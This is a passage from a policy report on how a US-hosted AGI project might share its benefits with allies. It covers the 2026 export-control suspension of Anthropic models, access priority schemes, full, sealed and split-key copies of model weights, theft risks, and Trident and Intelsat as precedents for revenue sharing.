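| 26 June | Still suspended | Selected American organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, with access from 1 July | Controls lifted, with Anthropic still negotiating wider access for partners at home and abroad |

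The American partners therefore got Mythos 5 back before the foreign ones did. On 1 July Anthropic added a notice that access to both models had been restored, but did not list who could use Mythos 5.

Allies may also have benefited from Anthropic's inability to separate foreigners from Americans. As a result, the order deprived American companies of the models too, which gave Washington a strong reason to lift it quickly. An allied AGI project would know exactly which government each user belonged to, so it could cut off one ally without inconveniencing anyone in the United States. There would then be much less domestic pressure to restore access.

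### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China.

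The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, so a user in Canberra needed a licence on the same terms as one in Moscow. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a request and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

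Commerce might reply that users with access can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates this reply and finds it weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

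Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presented the argument, made by defenders of the order, that export controls have always covered intangible technology. On this view, officials who fear that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities should stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. The R Street Institute objected that Commerce had imposed mandatory licensing for frontier models ten days after President Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly ruled it out.

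Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know how Commerce had reached the decision. Four of them asked whether it had followed the Act's process of interagency review and public notice, and what criteria it would use for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the responsible bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

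Even if the order was unlawful, that did little to help anyone who needed the models before it was withdrawn. The withdrawal also left open whether Commerce could issue another. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. An ally that relied on the general law would face the same risk as Anthropic's customers did. A project agreement could reduce this risk by giving members a standing licence that Commerce could suspend only after notice and for reasons listed in the agreement.

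### The trusted partners scheme

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. Diplomats told Reuters that delegates had raised the matter with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* describes the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban on foreigners.

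If the partner is a country, its government can decide which hospitals, banks and agencies use the model. But if Washington approves companies one by one, a British bank may have access while the British government doesn't, and the government has no entitlement of its own.

Allied access before the order had been of the second kind. Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, communications, power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). But the Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan says Anthropic had said it would give access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, so it's unclear how many foreign users had started. No European bank had Mythos, and the European Union was still asking for it. Britain's AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch,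 so one allied government had seen the model early, but only for testing.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that wider access was in America's own interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that somebody could shut it off at any moment, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. There is some evidence for this. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were planning to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain if governments built around American suppliers.

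But the Europeans' behaviour also suggests that Macron exaggerated. In early July the European Commission had just seen Washington switch off Mythos and already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, but it was still looking forward to more talks about getting Mythos through Glasswing. Buyers with no equally good alternative will probably accept some risk of losing access, and the better the American model is, the more risk they will accept. Macron's threat would be more effective if Europe had a comparable model of its own.

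The summit did not create the scheme. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and a group of cyber experts to share more information, but it did not promise access. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron described plans for a platform on which democracies would cooperate on common standards and security, with ministers to finalise the work in September. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the words "trusted partners", but he was referring to the American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5.

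By autumn the G7's discussions had turned from access to safety. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 20 October the digital ministers discussed how to report cyberattacks involving advanced AI and whether to adopt common methods of assessing risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

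France proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States had declined to join a statement with the other six G7 members and wanted to wait for its own assessment. An American official called the French plan vague and worried about bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report from early November. France intends to return to the subject in December, but its proposal does not cover access, and the G7 has adopted no scheme for it.

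### Forms of priority

The trusted partners scheme concerned who would be allowed to use a model. An ally would also want to know when it would get access, and an agreement could specify this in at least five ways.

| Form of priority | What the host promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day release | Allies get a new model on the day the host's own users do | The host's government may have had it for months |
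| Fixed delay | Allies get it a stated number of days after the host | The next model may arrive before the delay ends |
| Place in a queue | Allies get a new capability, or the chips to run it, in an agreed order | Those at the back may wait a long time |
| Right of first refusal | The host must offer a capability or spare capacity to allies before outsiders | The host can choose not to offer it to anyone |
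| Extra capacity in an emergency | An ally in a crisis goes to the front for a limited time | Several allies may have the same crisis |

Same-day release is the simplest arrangement, but the parties have to agree whose first use counts as the release. Anthropic has promised parts of the American government access to important new models before their release. This access is meant for testing, but an agency that spends two months looking for the dangerous things a model can do will also learn a lot about the useful things it can do. An ally that wanted equal access would have to define release as the first use by anyone outside the development team, or have its own testers take part in the pre-release testing. AISI's work on Fable 5 is a precedent for the second option.

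A fixed delay sets an ally back more when new models appear more often. If the delay is D days and a new model appears every R days, the ally has the newest model for a share of the time equal to 1 − D/R, or zero if D is larger than R. With a 90-day delay and one new model a year, the ally is up to date about 75 percent of the time. With a new model every six months, this falls to about half. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so an ally with a 90-day delay would have received Fable 5 six days after its successor came out. A better clause would limit the delay to a fraction of the time between models, or guarantee that the ally is never a full generation behind.

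A queue is most useful when a new model needs more chips than the project can spare. Suppose four allies each want 150,000 of the example project's 400,000 shareable chips during the month after a release. The first two get everything they asked for, the third gets 100,000 and the fourth gets none. Under a percentage rule, the example ally would have 33,200 chips whatever its place in the queue. Priority therefore greatly benefits allies near the front, but it can make a small contributor's share worthless if larger contributors are always ahead.

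The allies could take turns getting access first. The order could change with each model, or it could differ by field, so that a country with a strong pharmaceutical industry went first in biology and one with many old reactors went first in nuclear engineering. Every ally would then be first at least some of the time. The turns would not be equally valuable, though, and nobody knows in advance which model will bring the big improvement.

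A right of first refusal mainly protects an ally against outsiders. The United States and Australia have something like it for idle capacity on their shared satellites. In an AGI project, such a right would prevent the host from selling a new capability to a rich non-member while members waited. It wouldn't help an ally get a capability that the host wanted to keep for itself.

Extra capacity in an emergency is like insurance. If the example ally needed 100,000 chips for 30 days, it would use 72 million chip-hours, about a quarter of its annual 291 million. The host could treat these as an advance on the ally's later hours, so that other members got their time back. The agreement would have to define an emergency and decide who declares one, as the countries that share the C-17s do when they favour a member in an armed conflict. It would also have to cover emergencies that affect several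 allies at once, such as an attack on their power grids, perhaps by capping the emergency reserve and dividing it among the members claiming it in proportion to their ordinary shares.

### A delivery promise in court

The European Union's dispute with AstraZeneca in 2021 shows how far a buyer can rely on a promise of timely delivery. In August 2020 the European Commission ordered 300 million doses of the company's Covid-19 vaccine for the member states, to be delivered by the end of June 2021. AstraZeneca had delivered about 30 million by the end of March and about 100 million, a third of the order, by the end of June.

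Britain had ordered the same vaccine and got the output of the British plants first. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that the British government had insisted on this in an agreement reached three months before the European one. The Commission replied that its own contract listed British plants too, and that the company had guaranteed it had no conflicting commitments.

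The contract obliged AstraZeneca only to make its "best reasonable efforts". The Commission sued in April 2021, and in June a Brussels judge ruled partly for each side. The judge thought that AstraZeneca should have used its British plants for the European order. The Commission had asked for 120 million doses by the end of June, but the judge ordered only 80.2 million by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each dose not delivered on schedule. The company had already delivered more than 70 million of those doses. AstraZeneca stressed the court's finding that the Commission had no right of priority over the company's other customers. The two sides settled that September, with the last doses due by the end of March 2022, nine months late.

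A delivery date doesn't by itself give an ally priority. The Commission had a schedule, but no clause ranking it ahead of or equal to Britain when there wasn't enough for both. An AGI agreement would have to state where the ally ranks relative to the host and each other member, and make the delivery date an obligation rather than an aim.

Even a well-drafted clause might be enforced too late to be useful. The first ruling came nearly eight weeks after the case was filed, which is fast for a court, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks. An ally that sued over a withheld model and won just as quickly would have missed about two-thirds of the model's time as the newest. Extra hours or money afterwards would be poor compensation for a lost head start, although how much a delay matters varies a lot between uses.

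The European Union also showed that a host can block exports from a factory on its own territory. In March 2021 Italy, with the Commission's approval, stopped a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca vaccine doses to Australia. Australia was a friendly country and had a contract with the company, but governments under pressure at home tend to serve their own people first.

In some ways AI access should be easier to deliver than vaccines. Much of AstraZeneca's shortfall came from low yields at a plant in Belgium, which no promise could have fixed, whereas a host could give an ally access to the new model within minutes. A host that missed the date would have fewer excuses. It could still cite a shortage of chips or an unresolved safety problem, and the ally would find the safety claim especially hard to check.

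### Measuring, sharing and withdrawing

A tier is hard to measure because the ally can tell little from its name about what the tier allows. Fable 5 returned in July under the same name as in June, but it refused more harmless requests. The parties could agree on a large set of legitimate tasks in fields the ally cared about, run them regularly on the ally's version and the host's, and compare how many each completed. If the host's agencies completed 95 percent and the ally only 70 percent, the ally would have specific grounds for complaint. Priority is easier to measure once the parties agree which event the ally's wait is counted from, although the ally would need to see the host's internal records to know when that event happened.

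Permission to use a model is non-rival. The host can admit a tenth ally to the top tier without taking anything from the other nine except chip time, which they all compete for. Each new user adds some risk of a leak or misuse and reduces earlier users' lead. Places in a queue are rival, since one ally can move up only if another moves down. Releasing a model to all the allies on the same day avoids this and can still put them ahead of everyone outside the group.

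The host can withdraw an access tier faster than anything else on the list of six, as Anthropic's customers found. It can withdraw future priority just as easily, but it can't take back a head start that an ally has already used. An ally that spent a month repairing its power grid with the newest model would keep the repairs if Washington cut it off in the second month. Allies should therefore start with work whose results they can keep at home.

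Both units could hold their value well as models improve if the agreement defines them relative to the host. The agreement could extend the promise suggested for inference quotas, so that the ally gets the same model as the host's own agencies, on the same day and with the same safeguards. This would be a large concession, and the host would probably want exceptions for military and intelligence work. The ally would want those exceptions to be narrow, because they would cover many of the capabilities for which late access is most dangerous.

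Members would also want a tier above the one available to ordinary customers. MacAskill's draft would offer API access even to countries outside the project, so an ally promised only "access" would get something that non-members could buy. Its tier would have to include more, such as fewer safeguards, earlier access or a guaranteed number of chips.

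## Copies of the model weights

The main argument for giving each ally a copy of the weights is that the host can't take back a file already on the ally's own machines, whereas it can withdraw an access tier within hours.

### Why an ally would want the file

Compute hours, inference quotas, access tiers and priority all depend on the host continuing to provide them. If the host stops, the ally keeps the results of earlier work but can no longer use the model. A full copy of the weights on the ally's own chips would keep running. An ally with its own copy of Fable 5, for example, could have kept using it on the evening Washington suspended the model.

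The copy would be useful even if the host never cut anyone off. An ally that can fall back on last year's model has less to fear from a threat to end access, so it can disagree with the host more freely about other things.

An ally may also want a copy of the weights to keep its data confidential. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized countries should build frontier AI together because the leading states could otherwise copy their sensitive data, degrade their service or end it. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends running models for national defence on networks with no outside connection. With a copy, Australia could analyse its submarines' sonar recordings without sending them to an American data centre.

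An ally with the weights could also test the model for as long as it liked. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, would forbid the project from making an AI loyal to any single country. The allies would have more reason to believe the project had complied if their own engineers could look for signs of such loyalty.

Abecassis and colleagues point out that even downloadable models come with licences, and they warn defence planners against relying on a system with a revocable licence. Losing the licence seems less dangerous than losing access, because a government in a serious dispute with Washington might well ignore the licence, and the model would still run.

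### Full copies, sealed copies and fragments

"A copy of the weights" could mean three quite different arrangements, and only a full copy gives the ally everything described above.

| Arrangement | What the ally can do alone | What the host can still do | If relations break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy under the ally's control | Run, study, retrain and alter the model | Withhold newer versions | The copy keeps working on the ally's chips |
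| Sealed copy in the ally's data centre | Send requests and receive answers | Withhold the key | The copy works until the key expires or the machines restart |
| Encrypted fragment | Refuse to help unlock the model | Refuse to contribute its own fragment | The fragment is useless unless enough other holders cooperate |

A sealed copy relies on confidential computing, in which a chip processes data that the owner of the building can't read. The host sends the ally encrypted weights. Before the chips can use the weights, the chips must produce a signed report showing that they are genuine and running approved software. If the report is satisfactory, the host's server releases the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the last step, in which the chip decrypts the weights inside a region of its memory that hardware firewalls protect from access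 by the machine's operating system and administrators.

NVIDIA has published a design of this kind for commercial customers. The model's developer keeps exclusive control of the weights, even on the customer's premises, while the customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the system records. Under this design, an ally would get the confidentiality of a full copy but could not retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

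Whether an ally can keep using a sealed copy after a quarrel with the host depends mostly on the key. If the chips need a new key from the host every day, the ally has little more security than a customer using the model over the internet. A sealed copy is nearly as durable as a full one if the key lasts five years and the ally can restart its machines without anyone's permission. An ally offered a sealed copy should therefore negotiate the life of the key at least as hard as the number of chips.

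### How a split key works

MacAskill proposes the third arrangement, "if technically feasible". The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founding members, and two-thirds of the members (six) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. He intends this to stop the United States from taking the model for itself once the project has created AGI.

Cryptographers call this threshold encryption. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, which is a random number up to 78 digits long. Without the key, the encrypted file looks like random data. The project could then divide only the key among the members and let each of them store the whole encrypted file. This is simpler than dividing the weights themselves, which is what MacAskill's wording suggests.

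The standard way to divide a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives the members its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two members can draw the line and find its value at x = 0, which is the key. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could have any value at x = 0.

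To require six members instead of two, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the other five coefficients are random. The members receive f(1) through f(9), and the project destroys the original key. Any six members can work out the curve and therefore k. Five members who pool their fragments learn nothing about k, provided the project uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number.

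An ally with one fragment can therefore help block the model's use but can't use the model alone. Unlocking the weights takes six of the nine fragments, so the ally needs five other members to unlock them and three others to keep them locked. This is still a lot of influence for a small contributor. In MacAskill's draft, the eight founders other than the United States hold 15 percent of the equity between them, or less than 2 percent each on average, but each has as much say as the United States over unlocking the weights.

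The encryption doesn't quite match the draft's voting rules. Releasing weights and deploying a model are major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States has 52 percent of the votes, so it can block either decision alone. But any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights, so six allies could unlock a model that the United States had legally vetoed. The project could fix this by requiring the American fragment plus any five of the other eight. The United States would probably insist on this change, which would also let it keep the model locked indefinitely.

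A more serious problem is that chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Once six members have unlocked the weights, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them without the other members' agreement. The same may be possible during training, before anyone has encrypted the finished file. Split keys would protect the allies against the United States only if the project also trained and ran the model on sealed hardware, or if the members had some other control over the data centres, such as the kill switches in MacAskill's draft.

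In principle, chips can calculate with numbers that remain encrypted or split among several parties. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025) reviews these methods and their shortcomings for large models, then proposes a faster alternative. However, it mainly covers hiding users' data from the machines, rather than hiding the weights from the people who run the machines.

### Duplicating the model

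Apart from such schemes, there is no useful way to divide the weights. An eighth of the file would be useless on its own, because the model's abilities are spread across all of it.

Making another complete copy of the weights costs very little compared with training the model. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at about $480 million in 2025 and project $6.6 billion for 2028. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model, takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second. A copy for an eighth ally would cost the project little more than the disk. Research partnerships often share all their results with every member. At ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, every member is entitled to the full results, although the European Union pays far more than the others.

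The parties can still make an ally's rights depend on its contribution. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could have equal licensing rights or rights in proportion to their funding and contributions in kind. A licence might set how many chips can run the copy, whether the ally can retrain it, or how soon the ally gets the next version. A limit of 33,200 chips would give the example ally about the same capacity as its 8.3 percent of the compute hours. The host could enforce this limit on a sealed copy by releasing keys for only that many chips. With a full copy, the host would have to inspect the ally's data centres or trust the ally to comply.

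### The chips a copy needs

To run a model, an installation needs at least enough memory to hold the weights. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Engineers can halve this by storing each weight in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the newer B300 has 288.

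| Model | Memory for the weights | H100s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | 4 |
| Ten trillion weights, one byte each | 10,000 GB | 125 | 35 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the requests they are processing. Servers usually contain eight chips, so two H100 servers would be enough for the trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. Almost any government could afford that. A model ten times larger would need about sixteen such servers.

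Running the model for a small group of users takes far fewer chips than running it for a whole country. At the earlier rate of 1,000 tokens a second per chip, sixteen chips produce 16,000 tokens a second, enough to run 80 tasks at once at 200 tokens a second each. That might meet the needs of a small intelligence unit. With 33,200 chips, the example ally could run 166,000 such tasks at once.

Few allies have that many chips at home. Using a database of AI clusters, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in total in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. The example ally would need 42 percent of those 79,000 to match the computing power of its share in the project. If it had only a few thousand chips of its own, it would have to rent more, quite possibly from American companies, to get most of the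 value of its copy.

The chips are also mostly American. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that a country which builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology. After a break with Washington, an ally might be unable to buy replacement chips, but this would not quickly stop it from running its copy of the model. If a tenth of the chips failed every year, the ally would still have half of them after six and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

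### How a copy ages

A copy of the weights would keep working without updates, but it would lack information about new scientific papers and newly discovered software flaws. The ally could partly make up for this by supplying the model with recent documents. It could also retrain the model on local data. According to CNAS, most countries with model projects already do this with open-weight models, at a fraction of the cost of building their own.

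Retraining of this kind adapts a model but does not produce the next generation. To build that, the ally would need the project's training methods, its data and a very large cluster, none of which comes with the weights. An ally that had received a copy of Fable 5 at launch and then fallen out with the host would have been a version behind within three months.

Suppose that the usefulness of an old copy, compared with access to the newest model, halves every T months. If the host stops sending updates, everything the copy will ever do for the ally from then on is worth the same as:

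T ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T months of up-to-date access

If usefulness halves every year, the copy is worth about 17 months of access. If it halves every six months, the copy is worth less than nine. At either rate, a copy gives the ally time to find an alternative but doesn't make the ally permanently independent. The rate depends on the work, since a copy that translates well will continue to do so, while one that defends a power grid loses value as soon as attackers have something better.

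AGI could be an exception because it could do AI research. An ally with a full copy and enough chips could use it to develop a successor, which would make the copy worth far more than the formula suggests. MacAskill's draft treaty would prevent this while it was in force. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, and inspectors would check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. But an ally would most want a successor after the treaty had collapsed.

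### Britain's Trident missiles

Britain has relied on a similar arrangement for its nuclear deterrent since the 1960s. Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963, which Britain and the United States amended in 1982 to cover the current Trident missile, Britain "buys title to an agreed number of a shared stock", according to defence minister Luke Pollard's written answer to Parliament, *Trident Missiles* (2026). The stock is kept and maintained at Kings Bay in Georgia.

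NTI's *Nuclear Disarmament United States* puts Britain's share of the Trident missiles at 58. The Royal Navy collects missiles from the American store and fits them with warheads at Coulport in Scotland. Britain pays for upkeep every year in proportion to its share, according to a ministerial answer in CND's *Anne-Marie Trevelyan MP questions government on Trident D-5 missile*.

Sources disagree on whether Britain owns the missiles. Pollard says it buys title to them, NTI says it has title but technically doesn't own them, and Dombey says in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* that it rents them. The descriptions probably differ because Britain has a right to a certain number of missiles from the pool, not to particular ones.

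Ownership matters less than what Britain can do with a missile once it is on a submarine. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) explains that the prime minister can launch without outside input. In this respect, Britain has the equivalent of a full copy of the weights. But the missiles have to go back to the United States every few years for maintenance, and Britain buys the aeroshells for its warheads there. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an inquiry organised by the think tank BASIC, concluded that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, Britain's nuclear capability would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years", according to a press report archived by News Sniffer.

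The defence agreement behind this cooperation has no expiry date and is hard to terminate, but Chatham House still sees a risk that the United States could ignore it, or threaten to. Britain could develop its own missiles or try to adapt French ones, but either would be difficult, and developing its own would be very expensive. More than sixty years of access to American missiles have left Britain without the industry to replace them. An ally that relied on copies of an American model, and let its own AI laboratories decline, could end up in the same position.

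Under the original terms, Britain promised to use its Polaris submarines for the defence of the Western alliance, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake", according to the US Navy's *Polaris Sales Agreement*. An AGI agreement might usefully include a similar term, under which an ally would accept limits on how it used its copy of the weights in normal times but keep the right to decide for itself in an emergency.

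The comparison is weaker on ageing, because model weights go out of date much faster than missiles. A missile stays useful for decades with regular servicing. Britain has had Trident II on patrol since 1994 and can manage with occasional visits to Kings Bay. Weights need no servicing, but an ally with a copy would need a new version every few months.

### Copies that allies have already received

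The American company Meta has offered its Llama models to allied governments for national security work. It began in late 2024 with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan explains in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that governments can download the models, retrain them on secret data and run them on classified systems. Meta planned to consult the American government before adding more countries.

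These are full copies, but the United States gave up very little through the offer, because anyone could already download Llama. Llama's ordinary licence prohibits most military uses, as Abecassis and colleagues note, so Meta mainly gave the allies permission for those uses. Open models also tend to be some months behind the best closed ones. The Llama offer is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States would let an ally have weights that nobody else could get.

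No American company appears to have publicly given an allied government control of a closed frontier model's weights, although intelligence services could have such an arrangement in secret. Companies do offer versions that run locally. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined products from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI, and found that these products often change how a customer depends on the company without ending that dependence.

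American agencies can get more control over model weights when the models are open. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train NVIDIA's Nemotron models on isolated networks and own the resulting weights. Companies seem willing to give up control only of weights they were already prepared to publish.

### Theft and sealed hardware

The strongest objection to sharing copies is that somebody might steal one. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer and warned that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Either a thief or the ally could use the full weights to retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

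Each additional site increases the risk that the weights are stolen. If each site has an independent 2 percent chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one of nine sites does so is about 17 percent. In practice, attackers would choose the worst-defended country, so the whole project would be only about as secure as its weakest member. The loss would be permanent and would affect every member, including those that had guarded their own copies well.

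Defenders of sharing can reply that an ally's copy doesn't need to be readable. A thief who took the disks from a sealed installation would get only encrypted weights, and five of nine key fragments would not be enough to decrypt them. Irregular, a security company, notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, for models that need the report's two highest levels of protection.

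These techniques are at different stages. The mathematics of dividing a key is old and well understood, and the hard part is getting nine governments to run the procedure. Confidential computing for AI chips exists, but developers are still learning to use it at scale. Anthropic treats it as one component of protecting Claude's weights, and its technical paper with Irregular has a section on risks the method itself introduces. One forecaster, in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gave about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch services built on confidential computing by mid-2027.

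A data centre that could keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services is further away. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design that strictly separates systems and uses devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND believes such a centre could be built today with proven technology, but recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. The centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would suit a defence ministry better than a country's hospitals and companies. Official American guidance is also unfinished, since NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still a first public draft in July.

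Sealed hardware is particularly hard to secure at an allied site because the ally owns the building. Its government could give its best engineers months to take the machines apart, while a burglar might have only a few minutes with them. The host might post its own guards, but that would make the site less clearly the ally's.

The ally has the opposite worry. Its chips would have to be verified as genuine, and the company that verified them would probably be American, so Washington might order it to stop. The agreement could reduce this risk by letting the ally check its chips without contacting the manufacturer. It could also entrust the key to several members, using the same mathematics as MacAskill's scheme, so that the host could not withhold it alone. These measures would still protect the host against ordinary theft, and the ally could keep its copy running during a dispute with Washington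 as long as enough of the other members supported it.

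## Revenue and equity

For a host worried mainly about leaks and weapons, money is the safest thing to share. If the host paid an ally in money instead of model weights, the ally's data centres would hold no copy of the model to steal, and the payment wouldn't give another government a dangerous capability.

Money is also the easiest thing to divide, since the example ally's 8.3 percent of a $100 billion profit is exactly $8.3 billion. The ally doesn't have to predict at signing what it will want from AGI, because it can spend the money on anything for sale. It also doesn't need many AI engineers to spend it.

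The case for giving allies a share of revenue or equity is strongest if AGI is mainly a commercial technology, as William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar expect in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). If people use it mostly to write software, design products and run offices, most of its value will be earned as revenue, and an ally could receive a percentage of it.

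### How Intelsat shared money

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. Each country named a telephone company or government agency to invest on its behalf. The American investor was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose.

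Intelsat's 1971 operating agreement set the permanent rules, which tied each member's share of the investment to its use of the satellites. A member responsible for 4 percent of the members' total use had to hold 4 percent of the investment. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March from each member's usage charges over the previous six months, and no member could hold less than 0.05 percent.

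*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a negotiating paper, gives the example of a member with 3 percent of the investment and 4 percent of the use. That member would have to buy another 1 percent. The final agreement set the price at book value, roughly what Intelsat's assets had cost minus depreciation and debts. If book value were $400 million, the member would pay $4 million for the 1 percent, and the money would go to members whose shares had fallen.

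Members and outside customers all paid to use Intelsat's satellites. Intelsat used this income, in order, to cover running costs, set aside operating funds, repay part of the members' capital, and pay anything it owed to countries that had left. The rest went to the members as a return on their capital. The board had to set the rate of return close to the market cost of borrowing, with an allowance for risk. Independent auditors checked the accounts every year, and any member could inspect them.

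Because Intelsat's shares followed use, much of the money its members paid came back to them. A member with 4 percent of the use paid about 4 percent of the charges to members and received 4 percent of what was left after costs. Intelsat was therefore more like a cooperative supplying its members at cost than a company dividing large profits among its owners.

Some Intelsat members also made money outside the organisation. Many of the telephone companies that owned Intelsat controlled access to their home markets. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, cites an analysis which found that the owners generally added large markups to Intelsat's services, on top of their return as investors. They didn't have to share those markups with the other members.

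The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes in Intelsat. Votes depended on estimated use, which included domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. The interim rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined, but the permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40 percent. By 1996 Comsat, the American member, held 19 percent of the investment, still the largest stake among 139 members. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after years of competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables.

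### Whether Intelsat is a good model

MacAskill and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, prefer the satellite network Intelsat as a precedent for an AGI project because satellites, like AGI, were both commercially and strategically important. Other writers usually look to the Manhattan Project or CERN. The United States could have built the network alone. The American company Comsat raised $200 million in its first share sale, and investors wanted more than it had to sell. Washington chose to have partners anyway, mainly because a shared system would win friends in the Cold War.

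MacAskill and Hadshar like how quickly Intelsat was set up. Its founders signed the interim agreement two years after Congress created Comsat, partly because they left the hardest questions for later. Weighted votes kept the United States in charge while giving its allies some influence. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the much larger profits from AGI could make agreement easier, since even a small fraction would be worth an enormous amount. They don't claim that Intelsat is clearly better than the other models.

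Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes accept a shrinking share of a valuable system. But better telephone connections in France did not threaten the United States, and its military built separate satellites for classified traffic. The military uses of AGI would be harder to separate, because the same model could plan a factory or a missile campaign.

Tying shares to use would also be dangerous for allies. If the host ran the model constantly for its own research, the allies would have to sell it part of their shares at book value. Suppose the project's assets had a book value of $60 billion, but investors would pay $2 trillion for the whole project. An ally whose share fell from 8.3 to 4.3 percent would receive $2.4 billion for a stake worth $80 billion. Under Intelsat's rules, the ally could keep a larger share only if another member wanted a smaller one.

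### MacAskill's division of the equity

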